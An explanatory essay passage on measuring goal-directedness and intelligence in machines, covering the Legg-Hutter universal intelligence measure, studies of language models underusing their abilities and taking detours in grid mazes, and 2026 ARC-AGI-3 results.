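Morgan's canon does not guard against mistaking planning for reflex, and careless use of it makes that mistake more likely, as the popular story of the *Sphex* wasp shows. Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability, so the same detour can deserve different explanations in a monkey and an amoeba.

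It can also be hard to tell which explanation is the lower one. A single reflex is simpler than a plan, but Block's talking machine needs more reflexes than the universe has atoms. When a system copes with thousands of different obstacles, a separate reflex for each is no longer the modest explanation. The canon works best for a single action, like opening a gate, and becomes less useful as the number of different successes grows.

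### How a perfect torpedo scores

A system can have a goal without being good at reaching it. The simulated triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon was clearly an agent, though a poor one. FIDO was very good at reaching the one thing it steered toward. If intelligence means being good at reaching goals in general, measuring it requires combining a system's results across many tasks.

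Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a measure. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment rewards different things. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1.

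The intelligence of an agent *π* is then

Υ(*π*) = the sum, over all environments *μ*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, provided its rewards stay within the limit.

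Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Anyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth.

A perfect torpedo does badly on this measure. Suppose there were only three environments. In two of them, the agent chooses between a left and a right button, and only one gives a reward. The third is an open sea with a submarine in it. The torpedo's circuit always responds to the same input in the same way, so it presses the left button in both button environments. A simple learner, by contrast, tries both buttons, records the reward from each, and then usually presses the better one. All the figures are invented.

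| Environment | Length in bits | Weight | Torpedo's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button pays | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The right button pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A submarine in open sea | 20 | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

The torpedo scores 0.0625 and the learner 0.1125. The torpedo's perfect record at sea adds less than a millionth to its total, and a real sea would add even less because describing it would take far more than 20 bits. Legg and Hutter also rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple learner of this kind. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

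Another of their environments resembles the torpedo's wall. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which brings a small reward immediately, or climb, which brings nothing until it slides down on the next turn. Climbing earns more than five times as much in the long run. An agent that considers only its next reward usually rests, while an agent that adds up its next two rewards climbs.

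Calling a system intelligent entitles us to expect the action most likely to succeed, given what the system has been able to find out. Even a high score doesn't guarantee success on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets a note only by answering yes. Any intelligent player will be answering yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the man plans to shoot anyone who answers yes on that turn. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer no and survive.

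The definition is hard to turn into a practical test because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Scores also depend on the choice of programming language. In a language with a short built-in command for submarines, the sea might take 2 bits and each button world 6. The torpedo would then score 0.27 and the learner 0.05. Legg and Hutter expect reasonable languages to differ by only a few bits, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

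Block's objection to judging intelligence by behaviour applies here too, since a big enough table of stored responses would score as well as a planner. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know what a system will achieve.

### Doing less than one can

A low score on Legg and Hutter's measure can mean that a system lacks an ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second of these by itself. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use whatever abilities and resources one has to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

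(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result possible with its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In open water, FIDO would score close to 1 because it used all of its modest steering ability on every run.

The tests took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. Averaging nine readings reduces the typical error to a third of that.

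To find out what a model could do, the researchers also gave it the measuring task alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each made from the two blocks that seemed tallest when measured with errors of that size. Two blocks picked at random give a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated towers averaged 17 centimetres and the model's averaged 16.5, the model's score would be its gain over random picking divided by the simulation's gain, or 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

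In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and then build the towers while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with text from Wikipedia. The hardest task combined all of this with the measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 centimetres, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers.

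This measure can rank models in a different order than their results do. No model built the two equal towers perfectly under the interruptions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was the whole task, yet did no better than the others in the larger task. Telling a model that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. Telling it to "really go for it" improved them somewhat, but not enough to close the gap between its results and its abilities.

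A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish promptly, much as an animal saves energy while it looks for food. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, and the earlier doubts about identifying a system's goals also apply. The method also assumes that a model knows how to fit the parts of a task together. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always knew this, though on the two-tower tasks all of them needed a reminder that their first idea might not be the best.

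These models are old, and we can infer little about current ones from their exact scores. But the distinction still affects what we can expect. Someone who has seen a system do a job well in isolation knows it can do that job, but may still be disappointed when the job is one step of a longer one.

### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a problem much like the one at the wall. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, ran the model ten times on each grid, and compared its moves with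 the best routes, which they found using A*, a standard search method.

The model did worse on harder grids. In open grids all of its moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 66.6 per cent in mazes. The share fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model relying on habits such as heading for the upper right, because they would have helped on some versions of a grid and hurt on others.

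The researchers then blocked the route with a locked door. The model had to fetch a key first, and the instructions explained what the key and the door were. It reached the goal in all 100 runs.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the task became easier, but the model did slightly worse. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key.

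Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the same system can plan a route through a locked door and also be drawn to keys, somewhat as a mosquito is drawn to a warm plate. An observer who called the model a planner would have predicted its success with the locked door but not its detours to the useless key.

The researchers also found signs that the model has a rough map of the grid. They trained small programs to work out what was on each square from the model's internal numbers. On 11-by-11 grids, these programs identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but they recovered the walls poorly.

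This map may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the programs decoded. A model that heads the right way on an imprecise map has a goal but a poor representation of where things are. Some of this agreement must be luck, though, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good.

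Another set of programs tried to read the model's next ten moves. They got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time just before the model reasoned in writing about its move, and 66.5 per cent of the time just after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For the next five moves in a row, their best result was only 7.3 per cent, though guessing would give about 0.1 per cent. That result came from before the written reasoning, which seems to sharpen the next step at the expense of the longer plan.

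The evidence that the model uses its map is weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban network, which usually followed a plan that researchers had rewritten. Arghal and colleagues tried to change GPT-OSS-20B's moves by altering its internal numbers. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move.

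### Games without instructions

Arghal and colleagues showed their model the whole grid partly because language models, including leading ones, did badly when shown only part of it and often doubled back for no reason. That weakness matters in unfamiliar places, where a system has to explore before it can plan. Legg and Hutter made the related complaint that ordinary intelligence tests mostly measure what people already know how to do. They preferred tests that require learning along the way.

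ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Counting actions is sensible because, as Legg and Hutter remark, a system that tries a vast number of possibilities may eventually succeed without much intelligence.

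Models improved quickly on this test during 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. Several other models released that autumn scored below 11 per cent.

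About 500 members of the public had played the games for comparison. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96 per cent of levels, and it used about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have understood how a game works.

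Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order, using a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate test, where it could also write and run programs, it faced a maze with guards. It started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Nobody had listed these steps for it. This behaviour fits the problem-solving view very well. Astra also had a world model in the full sense, because it used the model to make predictions and corrected it when they failed.

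The score depends on the set-up as well as the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Another set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning. At the same effort setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 98.6 per cent in the other. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense long records.

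A less powerful model can also gain a great deal from memory and tools. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents, built from an open model, that test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of action. They keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. Running on a single graphics card without internet access, they scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. So the word "intelligent" may fit a model together with its memory and tools better than it fits the model alone, and anyone who removes the files should expect the system to behave differently.

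ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that it amounts to artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds explicit models of its surroundings. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The results give strong reason to expect Astra to find another route if someone blocks its path in a new game of this kind. They give less reason to expect this in a harbour, where the rules can change halfway through and it may be unclear what counts as arriving.
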